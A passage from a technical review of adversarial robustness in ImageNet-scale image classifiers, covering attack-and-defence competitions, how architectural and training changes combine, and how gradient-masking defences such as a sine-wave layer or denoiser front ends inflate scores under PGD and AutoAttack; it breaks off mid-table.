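Each step moved every pixel value by a tenth of the radius, up or down according to the sign of its entry in $g^{t+1}$. Suppose one value's rescaled gradient is +0.3, then −0.1, then +0.2. The running sum is +0.3, +0.2 and +0.4, so the attack raises that value at every step, whereas ordinary PGD would lower it at the second. TSAIL reasoned that a steadier direction depends less on quirks of the networks used to compute it and so transfers better. The attack caused errors on 78.2% of images, averaged over all the defences that counted.

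Other entries used median filters, random image transformations, and ensembles. Kurakin and colleagues point out that such preprocessing fails against an attacker who knows about it but can be effective against one who does not, and they give the winning denoiser as an example.

### CAAD 2018: one failure is enough

The 2018 contest used a much stricter rule, counting an image only if the classifier got it right under every attack. Xie and colleagues won with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attacks, about ten points ahead of the runner-up.

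The change of rule alone could account for most of the drop from the previous year's 95.3%. The winner failed at least once on 49.4% of the images. Its average accuracy across the 48 attacks could be anywhere from 50.6%, if every attack succeeded on all of those images, to 99.0%, if only one attack succeeded on each.

AutoAttack uses the same rule but computes its perturbations on the classifier under test. The CAAD attackers did not have the winner's weights, so 50.6% is not a white-box robust accuracy. A related denoising network from the same team did far worse under Qin and colleagues' white-box attack.

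The ten-point lead does not measure the effect of the denoising blocks either, because the entries differed in many other ways. Xie and colleagues' tests of networks with and without the blocks are better evidence of that effect.

### NeurIPS 2018: how far does the attacker have to go?

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that defending against generic transferred perturbations is much easier than defending against an attack aimed at a particular model. Their contest therefore let each attack query the model with up to 1,000 generated images for every test image. The model returned only its predicted class, without probabilities or gradients. To keep the computation manageable, they used the classes of Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are 64 by 64 pixels.

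Attackers looked for the smallest change, measured by ℓ₂ distance, that caused an error, rather than staying within a fixed radius. For each image, the organisers took the smallest distance found by any of the five best attacks. A classifier's score was the median of these distances, which is the distance at which measured robust accuracy falls to 50%.

A median does not reflect how easily the more fragile images break. A classifier with breaking distances of 0, 0, 3, 4 and 5 has a median of 3, and one with distances of 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5 has a median of 2. The first classifier would win even though it gets two of its five images wrong without any attack.

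Several rules shut out tricks that might have defeated the attacks without making a classifier more robust:

- A classifier had to give the same answer to the same image every time.
- It could not remember earlier images, so it could not recognise an altered copy of one it had already seen.
- It had to answer within 40 milliseconds.
- If it returned an error on a valid image, the attacker succeeded.

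The organisers did not have time to run every attack against every classifier on every image. With 100 attacks, 100 classifiers, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, that would have taken two billion queries and up to 925 days on one GPU. They ran elimination rounds on 10 and then 20 images and dropped the weaker half each time, which cut the running time to at most 82 days.

The winning team, Petuum-CMU, used the TRADES form of adversarial training. It trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 separately and took a weighted sum of their logits, giving the ResNet-152 half the weight. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which describes the method, reports a mean breaking distance 11.41% larger than the runner-up's, although the official ranking used medians.

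The runner-up, Wilson, also averaged three adversarially trained networks: two ResNet-18s and an Inception-V4. The team said the ensemble mainly improved accuracy on unaltered images. The third-place entry was a single ResNeXt-50, trained on the smallest perturbations that fooled it instead of the most damaging ones within a radius. Neither of the top two teams reported how its networks scored individually, so the ranking does not show how much an ensemble adds.

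After the contest, Brendel and colleagues ran four white-box attacks on the three winning defences. The winners had done much better than the baselines under the contest's own attacks, but little of that advantage carried over to the white-box attacks.

The attackers had improved too. JeromeR, the winner of the untargeted track, computed promising directions on its own networks and used its queries to find how far it had to move along each direction to change the target model's prediction. It then refined the best result with a random walk along the decision boundary. Adversarially trained networks gave better directions than ordinary ones.

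Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who came second in the targeted track, designed their attack to withstand filters. They had noticed that the 2017 winners used denoisers and random transformations, both of which remove fine detail, so they drew their attack's random changes from smooth, coarse patterns that such a filter would leave in place. An entry that relies on filtering can lose its advantage within a year once attackers expect it.

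### CVPR 2021: attacks on defences with nothing hidden

In *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) describe a contest in which more than 1,600 teams wrote white-box attacks. All the defences relied on adversarial training, had no randomness and had usable gradients. The contest had three stages:

1. Teams attacked 15 published defences, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, on 1,000 images from each dataset.
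2. The best 100 teams' programs ran on 15 secret defences, again with two for ImageNet. One of those two was Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 with denoising blocks.
3. The best 20 teams' programs ran on the same secret defences with 10,000 images from each dataset.

The programs could compute gradients on the secret defences while running, so the secrecy only stopped teams from tuning an attack to each defence in advance. The score was the average error rate over the 15 classifiers, which gave CIFAR-10 13/15 of the weight.

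An attack could use fewer than 100 gradient calculations per image on average, along with fewer than 200 forward passes. AutoAttack can spend many times that on a robust image. The contest was therefore mostly a test of efficiency, and the leading teams concentrated on how to spend a small budget:

| Team | Final score | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|
| green hand | 51.104 | gives up on images that look too hard, and makes each restart longer than the last |
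| UM-SIAT | 50.961 | divides the logits by the correct class's lead, and tries nine target classes on weaker defences |
| S3L | 50.955 | attacks at twice the radius first, and skips the images that survive |
| BorderLine | 50.895 | starts by pushing the network's outputs towards those for another real photograph |
| Kanra | 50.888 | makes many short restarts, then a longer run from the most promising results |
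| BalaBala2020 | 50.887 | spends more iterations on robust images, and reuses perturbations from other images |

The six scores lie within 0.22 points of one another. The final stage covered 150,000 pairs of a classifier and an image, so the 0.001 points between fifth and sixth place come to one or two pairs. S3L suggested that the finish was close because the teams were competing over only about 10% of the images. It estimated that about half the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible.

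Only BorderLine's tests on the first-stage defences include a comparison with a baseline. Plain PGD scored 46.18. Adding output-diversified initialisation, a published technique that first moves the image so that the logits shift in a random direction, raised this to 51.76. BorderLine's full attack reached 52.40, and green hand won the stage with 52.53. The published technique was therefore enough to gain most of the winner's 6.35-point margin over plain PGD, and the best new ideas added less than a point.

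Liu et al. (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, developed the winning method further and tested it on nearly 50 defences. It gave lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case and used a tenth of the iterations on average, which matters for anyone with limited computing time.

### CVPR 2022: a ranking without a known test

The Art of Robustness workshop at CVPR 2022 included a Robust Classification Challenge, which again ranked defences. The challenge had a 20-minute session on 19 June (ArtofRobust Workshop, 2022). In a paper from May, Pei and colleagues reported an interim second place in Phase II, using a tiny ConvNeXt and a layer that hides the network's gradients.

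The contest repository, OpenI's *CVPR 2022 ART OF ROBUSTNESS WORKSHOP Model Defense Challenge*, gives the goal as building "robust models against noises". It does not specify the attacks, the perturbation radii or the scoring rule, and "noises" could include random corruption. A high place in this contest therefore cannot substitute for an AutoAttack score.

Pei and colleagues' placing is weak evidence of how the competition tested entries, because their score may have come from parts of the entry other than the layer. If the layer did contribute much, at least some of the attacks probably used the submitted network's own gradients, since Kurakin and colleagues had already warned that defences based on gradient masking are highly vulnerable to transfer attacks.

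Other contests have moved away from asking teams to submit ImageNet classifiers. *Workshop at AAAI 2022* (AdvML Workshop, 2022) describes a contest in which teams supplied training data for CIFAR-10 networks. A contest at CVPR 2026 ranked attacks on vision-language models for driving.

### Why access to the classifier changes the winner

A short calculation shows why filters and unusual designs do well when attackers cannot see the defence. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the correct class's lead on the attacker's own network, and $g_t$ the gradient of the same lead on the defence. The attacker moves every pixel value by ε against its sign in $g_s$. Let $q$ be the share of $\|g_t\|_1$ that comes from values where the two signs agree. If the defence is locally linear, its lead falls by

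$$\varepsilon\, g_t^\top \mathrm{sign}(g_s) = (2q - 1)\,\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_1$$

A white-box attacker has $q = 1$ and gets the full drop. With $q = 0.7$ the drop is 40% of that, and with $q = 0.6$ it is 20%. A filter that lowers $q$ from 0.7 to 0.6 therefore halves the damage from transfer attacks, even if it makes no difference to a white-box attack. An ensemble with unusual members can do the same. In 2017, attackers probably had similar values of $g_s$, because the organisers deliberately chose a task with many existing classifiers to build on. TSAIL's eight networks, for example, were all versions of Inception or ResNet.

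Queries reduce this advantage, because the attacker can try several directions on the defence and keep the one that works best. They also make hiding gradients useless, because the attacker doesn't need them. All three top defences in the NeurIPS 2018 contest relied on adversarial training.

The 2026 contest shows how much a hidden model can change a ranking of attacks. According to *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), the first phase used known models and the second added a hidden one. Two teams using attacks designed to transfer between models rose from fifth to first and from eighteenth to second, while the first-phase leader finished fifth. In 2021, the team green hand led all three stages. Its program had not seen the secret defences beforehand, but it could compute their gradients. The comparison is loose because the 2026 teams changed their entries between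 phases and the organisers disqualified some of them.

When a defence contest uses published gradient attacks, teams can run the attacks themselves before submitting and keep whatever raises the score. A classifier can then score well either because few adversarial examples exist within the radius or because its gradients don't help the attacks find them. Organisers who accept any classifier and attack it only through its gradients cannot tell from the score which explanation is right. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the defences themselves, and Brendel and colleagues avoided it by giving attackers only the predicted class.

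## How are the three techniques combined, and how much does each add?

No team appears to have published an ImageNet entry that combines adversarially trained ensembles, smooth activations and non-local denoising and reports how much each added. Several entries combined two of them. The best evidence on how such components interact comes from experiments that changed one part of a network, or one training setting, at a time. In one series, seven changes to a ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy by a total of 15.9 points when tested separately, but by only 9.5 points when combined. In another, one change raised it by 1.5 points and a second lowered it by 0.7, but together they raised it by 5.3.

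### What competition teams have combined

The CVPR 2022 team WindPassStreet describes its solution as "a simple and effective way to reach a robust model" but gives no components, radii or scores. Pei and colleagues entered a ConvNeXt in the same challenge. ConvNeXt uses GELU, a smooth activation, by default, but their gradient-hiding layer is not a denoising filter.

The older entries have fuller descriptions. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* describes the 2017 winner, which averaged the logits of four networks, each with its own learned denoiser. Two of the four networks came from earlier work on adversarial training. The CAAD 2018 winner, by Xie and colleagues, was a single adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 with a non-local denoising block after every residual block. Both entries used standard designs with ReLU.

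According to the repository *caad 18*, the third-place entry in the 2018 contest put a crude filter in front of an ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers. The filter added mild random noise to the image and kept only the two most significant bits of each colour value. Two bits leave four levels per colour, so a change of 4/255 affects only values near a boundary between levels, but it can move those by a whole level. The team also tuned the defence against its own attack.

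Another team in the 2017 contest combined adversarially trained networks with a median filter and found that the combination withstood most types of attack. Kurakin and colleagues also report that attackers developed smoothed adversarial examples during the contest, which fooled such defences up to 50–60% of the time.

Outside competitions, *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) tested filters, including non-local means, on ImageNet by feeding filtered copies of each image to one classifier. No single filter worked against all 11 attacks, and a combination of filters did better than any one of them. The comparison varied only the filters, so it cannot separate their effect from that of adversarial training or a smooth activation.

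The 2017 and 2018 entries predate AutoAttack. The nearest substitute for an AutoAttack score is the 41.0% accuracy at 4/255 listed in the ARES benchmark for a denoising ResNet-152 related to the CAAD winner.

### Assembling all three

A team combining all three techniques would have to make most changes to the network before adversarial training, because training fits the weights to a particular design. The table gives rough estimates of the resources each technique needs and the gains researchers have measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

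| Step | Added cost | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Replace ReLU with GELU | no parameters, slightly more training memory | 9.1 points on a ResNet-50 with one-step training |
| Add four denoising blocks | at least 9% more parameters in a ResNet-152 | no matched test |
| Train adversarially, two attack steps | three times the computation of ordinary training | from near zero to 46.5% for a ConvNeXt-T |
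| Average three networks | three times the training and prediction | no test with adversarially trained ImageNet networks |
| Run AutoAttack at one radius | about 5% of a 50-epoch training run | none |

The backbone comes first because it determines which of the other steps still help. Its starting weights can also affect the final score and the training time. In the ARES tests, Liu and colleagues found that a ViT-B reached 42.8% when adversarial training started from the image half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, compared with 49.7% from random weights. Starting a Swin-B from ImageNet-21K weights made almost no difference to the final score (57.4% against 57.3%), but the network was competitive after 100 epochs instead of 300. With three attack steps, that is 400 passes per image instead of 1,200.

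A smooth activation such as GELU or SiLU has to replace ReLU before ordinary training. The change adds no parameters, but training needs slightly more memory because the smooth activation's slope depends on the exact input, which the computer must store, while ReLU's slope depends only on whether the output is positive.

A denoising block is easier to add to a trained network, because its output is $x_i + W y_i$ and initializing $W$ to zero leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The block still has to be added before adversarial training, because that training determines how much of the filtered signal $W$ adds.

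The memory cost depends on where the block goes. Softmax non-local means computes a weight for every pair of positions, so the first stage of a ResNet is by far the most expensive:

| Stage | Positions | Channels | Weights between positions | Entries in the dot-product matrix $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 256 | 9.8 million | 65,536 |
| 2 | 784 | 512 | 614,656 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 196 | 1,024 | 38,416 | 1.0 million |
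| 4 | 49 | 2,048 | 2,401 | 4.2 million |

At 32 bits per number, the first-stage weights take 39 megabytes per image, or 1.3 gigabytes for a batch of 32. To make training feasible in the network with a denoising block after every residual block, Xie and colleagues compared each position with a pooled map that had a quarter as many positions, which cuts this memory to a quarter. In the early stages, the dot-product filter can avoid storing these weights by computing the small matrix $M$ instead.

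The 1×1 convolutions in four denoising blocks add about 5.6 million parameters to a ResNet-152, which has about 60 million. Putting a denoising block after every residual block would add about 53 million, nearly doubling the parameter count.

The next step is adversarial training, which takes more time than ordinary training but hardly any more memory, because the attack steps run one after another. A 50-epoch run with two attack steps takes 150 passes per image, and 25 further epochs at 8/255 would add 75. Drawing a random radius for each image would take no more computation than using a single radius. It would probably flatten the robustness curve and lower the score at 4/255, but this is an inference from networks trained at one radius.

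Averaging comes last so that a team can train the ensemble members separately, on different machines or at different times. Some of the top RobustBench models that Reznik and colleagues examined share trained weights, so a team that downloads its members should check for this.

Finally, the attack has to compute gradients through every filter and every ensemble member at once, because an attack on one part may miss the combined classifier's weaknesses. AutoAttack takes roughly as much computation as 3,600 training passes on an image that is still classified correctly after all its attacks. If half of 5,000 test images are, one evaluation takes about 9 million passes, compared with 192 million for the 50-epoch training run. An ensemble of three models triples the computation for both evaluation and training.

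Evaluation can still be slow. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which combines predictions from a network's own layers, reports that running AutoAttack on 1,024 images took several hours on an A100 GPU. For quick checks during development, the researchers used 128 images and only the first two attacks. For a score near 50%, the sampling error with 128 images is about nine percentage points either way, which is larger than most of the gains being compared.

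### From ResNet to ConvNeXt, one change at a time

Croce and Hein converted a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T and adversarially trained each version for 16 epochs at 4/255, with a one-step attack. Three of the changes were a patch stem, GELU, and depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately and let the network be wider for the same number of parameters. They tested seven of the eight possible combinations:

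| Patch stem | GELU | Depth-wise convolutions | Clean accuracy | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 60.7% | 28.1% |
| – | yes | – | 61.8% | 29.6% |
| – | – | yes | 63.0% | 28.5% |
| yes | – | – | 61.4% | 27.4% |
| yes | – | yes | 63.4% | 29.1% |
| yes | yes | – | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| yes | yes | yes | 64.6% | 35.0% |

GELU added 1.5 points to the original ResNet-50, 6.0 points to the version with a patch stem, and 5.9 points to the version with a patch stem and depth-wise convolutions. The interaction between two changes A and B is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

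$$I = R_{AB} - R_A - R_B + R_0$$

Here $R_0$ is the robust accuracy with neither change. For the patch stem and GELU, $I$ = 33.4 − 27.4 − 29.6 + 28.1 = 4.5 points, which is three times the effect of GELU alone. The patch stem alone lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 points, so a team that had tested it only by itself would have rejected it.

Each score comes from one training run tested on 1,000 images, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain. It is unlikely to be pure chance, because GELU added about six points in both comparisons that included the patch stem. The choice of attack is less of a concern. The scores come from AutoAttack's two APGD components, and adding FAB and Square lowered none of the scores of the seven finished networks tested this way at 4/255.

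The remaining steps to ConvNeXt raised the score from 35.0% to 37.9%, but not steadily. Using blocks that are wider in the middle lowered it by 2.2 points, and using fewer activation and normalisation layers lowered it by another 1.8. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation then raised it by 2.5. Each figure applies only at that point in the sequence, so the same change might affect the original ResNet differently.

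Results were similar with longer training. After 100 epochs, the version with all three changes scored 44.0%, closing most of the gap between the ResNet-50 with GELU (36.7%) and the ConvNeXt-T (46.2%). The modified ResNet and the ConvNeXt also needed a stronger training attack. With only one step, they suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the one-step attack but not stronger ones. Croce and Hein prevented this by using up to three steps for the modified ResNet and up to two for the ConvNeXt. Going from one step to three doubles the computation per epoch, so an architectural change that adds no computation by itself can greatly increase the computation needed for training.

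### Seven gains that shrank in sequence

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, trained more than 150 ImageNet models to find changes that make a ResNet-50 more robust without adding parameters. They tested changes separately, then added the promising ones in sequence. The table shows the gains under ten-step PGD at 4/255.

| Change | Gain alone | Gain in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| More blocks in the first three stages, fewer in the last | 2.9 | 2.9 |
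| Convolutions split into two groups of channels | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Wider stem, and later reduction of resolution | 1.6 and 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| No batch normalisation at the start of each block | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **15.9** | **9.5** |

Every change after the first added less when applied on top of the earlier ones than it did alone. This is partly because the parameter budget was fixed, so Peng and colleagues had to make the network narrower to fit the squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel by a factor that depends on the whole feature map.

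Some changes worked less well together than separately. Three adjustments to the network's width scored 31.3%, 32.1% and 32.0% separately but 31.0% together, barely above the original 30.4%. Using SiLU, a smooth activation, inside the squeeze-and-excitation blocks helped when the rest of the network used ReLU, but lowered the score by 1.2 points when the rest already used SiLU.

Peng and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on finished networks, which had undergone longer adversarial training. Their final 26-million-parameter network scored 44.1%, compared with 35.0% for a standard ResNet-50 trained with the same settings. The 9.2-point gain is close to the 9.5 points measured with PGD, so PGD does not seem to have inflated the total gain, though it may have been inaccurate for individual steps. Larger versions with 46 and 104 million parameters scored 46.3% and 48.9%.

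The low-compute one-step training that Peng and colleagues used for screening would have been misleading for newer designs. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T were not robust at all when trained this way. Peng and colleagues attribute this to those networks needing a different optimiser and smaller learning rates. A component test on a modern backbone therefore needs a training recipe that works for that backbone.

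### Training settings change the result too

In the ARES tests, Liu and colleagues brought their Swin-S to 55.6% under AutoAttack by adding RandAugment, then Mixup, label smoothing and weight averaging. Mixup's gain of 5.2 points was measured with RandAugment already in place, so it could be larger or smaller in another order. Three of the four additions showed larger gains under PGD than under AutoAttack. Label smoothing, for example, added 1.1 points under PGD and 0.5 under AutoAttack, although differences this small are within the sampling error for 1,000 images.

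Tang and colleagues switched 11 training techniques on and off in networks such as ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16. Adversarial training was one of the 11, so they mostly tested the other ten on networks trained without it. Data augmentation, which included Mixup, usually lowered robustness to the worst of several attacks. The opposite result in the ARES tests suggests that Mixup helps mainly when combined with adversarial training, but this is uncertain because the two studies used different networks and attacks.

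Tang and colleagues found no technique that helped every architecture. Using the optimiser AdamW instead of the older SGD raised a MobileNetV3's score under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%, but usually made ResNets less robust. Heavy augmentation could also interfere with adversarial training. A ViT-B/16 with its usual augmentation failed to train when every image was adversarial, but trained successfully when half the images were clean and the rest were attacked at the tiny radius of 0.5/255. Other teams have since combined heavy augmentation with full adversarial training, so the failure was probably due to the particular settings.

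### Why separate gains do not add up

Two components can make the same images robust. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, a smooth activation alone makes 50 more images robust, denoising blocks alone make 40 more images robust, and 30 images are in both groups. If the combined network keeps exactly these gains, it has 60 more robust images, not 90, and the interaction is −3 percentage points. The interaction can also be positive, as it was for GELU and the patch stem, when some images become robust only with both changes.

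For the three techniques in competition entries, there are more specific reasons to expect overlap:

- **Smooth activations and modern backbones.** The gain from replacing ReLU is already part of the baseline score of ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT. This is a fact about the designs.
- **Denoising blocks and attention.** The blocks should add less to a transformer, whose attention layers already do something similar. This is an inference from the formulas, and it needs a test on an adversarially trained transformer.
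- **Denoising blocks and smooth activations.** Both may help by making adversarial training easier, in which case a network that has one would gain less from the other. This is an inference too, and a weaker one, because the explanation for the blocks is itself uncertain.
- **Ensembles and shared components.** Giving every member the same activation, blocks and recipe may make their weaknesses more alike, which would reduce the gain from averaging. This is an inference, and nobody has measured it for ImageNet ensembles of this kind.

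A fixed computing budget can reduce the gain further, because a component that helps when a team has resources to spare may help less than another use of the same resources. For example, the memory for denoising blocks could instead go to a larger batch or a wider network.

### The experiment that would settle it

Each of the three components can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. A fair test would train all eight on the same backbone, such as a ResNet-50, with the same data, augmentation and perturbation radius.

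| Network | ReLU, null blocks | GELU, null blocks | ReLU, denoising blocks | GELU, denoising blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Three small networks, averaged | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each technique's "off" setting also needs careful design. Null blocks keep the parameter count equal if the denoising blocks use the dot-product filter, which has no learned maps of its own. The large network should take three times as much computation per image as each small one. Networks with ReLU should be trained separately in the ordinary way, and each combination should get the same amount of tuning, because smooth activations and larger networks can need different settings.

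All eight classifiers should be tested with AutoAttack at several radii. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and testing at these radii would show whether a component improves robustness at all of them or only at some. Attacking the same 5,000 images each time would remove most of the error from some samples being easier than others. Training each classifier three times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

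Even with all eight scores, a component's share depends on when it joins the sequence. One solution is to average its gain over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. In Croce and Hein's results, GELU added 1.5 points when it came before the patch stem and 6.0 when it came after, so its share is 3.75 points. The patch stem lowered the score by 0.7 points when it came first and raised it by 3.8 when it came second, so its share is 1.55. The two shares sum to the full gain of 5.3. Three components have six possible orders, and the eight scores are enough to compute the gains in all of them. The interactions should be reported alongside the shares, because a share of 3.75 doesn't show that GELU added little without the patch stem.

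The experiment would take a manageable amount of compute, about as much as the *RobArch* project used. If each large network counts as three small ones, the eight combinations take 24 training runs. At 150 passes per image each, these runs total 3,600 passes, and AutoAttack at four radii adds roughly a fifth. *RobArch*'s 150 models, at about 30 passes each, took some 4,500. A second set of runs on a ConvNeXt-T, with ReLU as the "off" setting for the activation, would show whether the shares measured on a ResNet also hold for the kind of network that now leads the rankings.

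## How can an entry score well without being robust?

An entry can score well without being robust if its gradients mislead the attacks that test it. In one paper, adding a layer that barely alters the image raised an undefended ResNet-50's score under PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 97.4%, although the images that fool the plain network should still fool the modified one. AutoAttack is harder to mislead, but it can also greatly overestimate robustness. It measured 90.8% robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 classifier, but an attack designed for that classifier reduced this to 18.2%.

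### Gradient masking and its warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask its gradients from an attacker. It can include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can make random choices inside the classifier, so that any single gradient is unreliable. It can also use a very long chain of computations, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

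"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a 2018 conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Two of the seven were for ImageNet, and both fell to 0% accuracy.

Athalye and his co-authors list five results that suggest masking:

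- FGSM, with its single step, does more damage than PGD.
- A transfer attack or a gradient-free attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling within the radius finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger radius hardly lowers accuracy.

In each case a stronger attacker does no better than a weaker one, which can only happen if the stronger attacker's search has failed. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

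Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers for paper ballots and found masking in a small ResNet when the attacks used cross-entropy. At a radius of 255/255, where an attacker can replace the whole image, accuracy was still 16% under a version of PGD with momentum. On one of the networks, FGSM reduced accuracy to 0% at that radius, but the iterative attacks did not.

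Finding these signs is stronger evidence than not finding them. Gonçalves and colleagues ran several of the checks on A3, their module that rescales a network's channels. A3 passed them, because accuracy fell with more attack steps and with a larger radius, and Square was the weakest attack. Yet A3's gain was much smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a module can pass the checks and still have an inflated PGD score.

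### The Gradient Concealment Module

Pei and colleagues, whose CVPR 2022 entry was in second place at one stage, make no secret of hiding gradients. Their Gradient Concealment Module needs no training. It adds a sine wave to each input value $x$ of a finished network:

$$g(x) = x + a\sin(wx), \qquad g'(x) = 1 + aw\cos(wx)$$

The height $a$ is $10^{-8}$ and the frequency $w$ is $10^{20}$. A sine never exceeds 1, so no value changes by more than $10^{-8}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding so little to a number above 0.25 leaves the stored number unchanged. But the slope changes greatly, because $aw$ is $10^{12}$. The 1 in the formula, which carries the true gradient, is lost next to a term about a trillion times larger.

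That term also has an unpredictable sign. The wave repeats every $6 \times 10^{-20}$, far less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so the cosine is as likely to be negative as positive at any pixel. FGSM and PGD under a per-pixel limit use only the signs of the gradient, and about half of those signs are wrong.

In the toy cat-and-dog classifier, the signs that raise the loss for the image (100, 150, 200) are (−, +, −), and FGSM at 4/255 reaches (96, 154, 196), which is classified as a dog. If the three cosines have the signs (+, −, −), the attack instead follows (−, −, +) and reaches (96, 146, 204). The cat's lead rises from 1 to 2, so the attack has made the classifier more confident in the right answer. But the classifier still classifies (96, 154, 196) as a dog, with or without the layer.

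On ImageNet, Pei and colleagues report attack robustness, not robust accuracy:

| ResNet-50 | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.6% | 31.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| With the sine layer | 98.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% |

The last figure works out to 76.5% of all images. The ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues adversarially trained for this radius kept 33.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. If 76.5% were the true robust accuracy, a ResNet-50 with no adversarial training would be more than twice as robust as a much stronger network that had it, which is not believable.

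Two of the warning signs appear in the paper's own results. At 8/255, FGSM did more damage than PGD on all nine networks that had the layer. Accuracy also stopped depending on the radius. The next table shows an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under PGD:

| Radius | 0 (clean) | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 89.7% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 64.6% | 55.2% |
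| With the layer | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

Pei and colleagues present the flat second row as stability, but a simpler explanation is that PGD had become little more than random noise, which adversarially trained networks withstand easily.

The layer gives almost no protection against an attacker who ignores it. At 8/255, an attack can move each value by 0.031, about three million times as far as the layer does. An image that fools the plain ResNet-50 passes through the layer almost unchanged, so it should also fool the protected network unless it lies almost exactly on the decision boundary. Since PGD reduced the plain network's accuracy to 0.0%, the same images should reduce the protected network's accuracy to close to 0%.

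A white-box attacker can do this without a second network by using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had described four years earlier. The attacker computes the output as usual but, when computing the gradient, replaces the layer that lacks a usable slope with a similar function that has one. For any layer with $g(x) \approx x$, the replacement is $x$, which has a slope of 1.

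Pei and colleagues tested only FGSM, PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, all of which follow the gradient. They suggest that data augmentation can help against black-box attacks, but they report no transfer or query-based attacks. Their results are therefore no evidence that the layer makes a network more robust.

### A denoiser that misled AutoAttack

An entry can score well without being robust even when nothing in its design looks suspicious. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* put an ordinary denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. The researchers froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch and with a very small learning rate. The denoiser still returned nearly the same image it received, so clean accuracy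 hardly changed.

On ImageNet at 4/255, they put this front end on a vision transformer with ordinary training, which had 0% accuracy under PGD without it:

| Attack on the transformer with the front end | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 79% |
| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 48% |
| Square | 21% |
| PGD with BPDA, skipping the front end | 0% |

Square did much better than the gradient-based attacks, so AutoAttack would have printed its warning. The researchers then removed that safeguard by building an ensemble of three such classifiers and picking one at random for every prediction. Because each query may go to a different network, the output also changes for reasons unrelated to Square's change to the image, and comparing outputs no longer shows which changes help. Their best ImageNet ensemble had 63% accuracy under AutoAttack's attacks, above the leaderboard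 record of the time, and 0% under BPDA. The sample was only 200 images, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The highest score came on CIFAR-10, where the classifiers behind the front ends had received some adversarial training. The attacks in the table used a radius of 8/255. For the transfer attack, the researchers computed adversarial examples on a classifier without its front end and submitted them to the full ensemble.

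| Training radius of the classifiers | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack ranked the three ensembles in reverse order of robustness, so a contest that used it would have given first place to the least robust one.

The AutoAttack column includes Square, which the researchers added to the software's setting for randomised models. To check whether randomness alone caused the large errors, they also tested random ensembles of three different designs without front ends. AutoAttack worked well on these, giving scores slightly below the members' average accuracy under PGD. The large errors required both randomness and masked gradients.

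RobustBench would have rejected the ensemble for its randomness, but it could have admitted a single classifier with the front end. Even a flagged score for such a classifier can be far too high. With a training radius of 2/255, Square lowered one such classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%, while the transfer attack lowered it to 15.2%.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* proposed a defence that gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It then combines predictions from many of the network's layers using a rule called CrossMax. After rescaling the scores, CrossMax takes each class's third-highest score across the layers, which stops one badly fooled layer from determining the prediction.

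Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it at 8/255. Every row of the table except AutoAttack and the last one adds to the PGD attack above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
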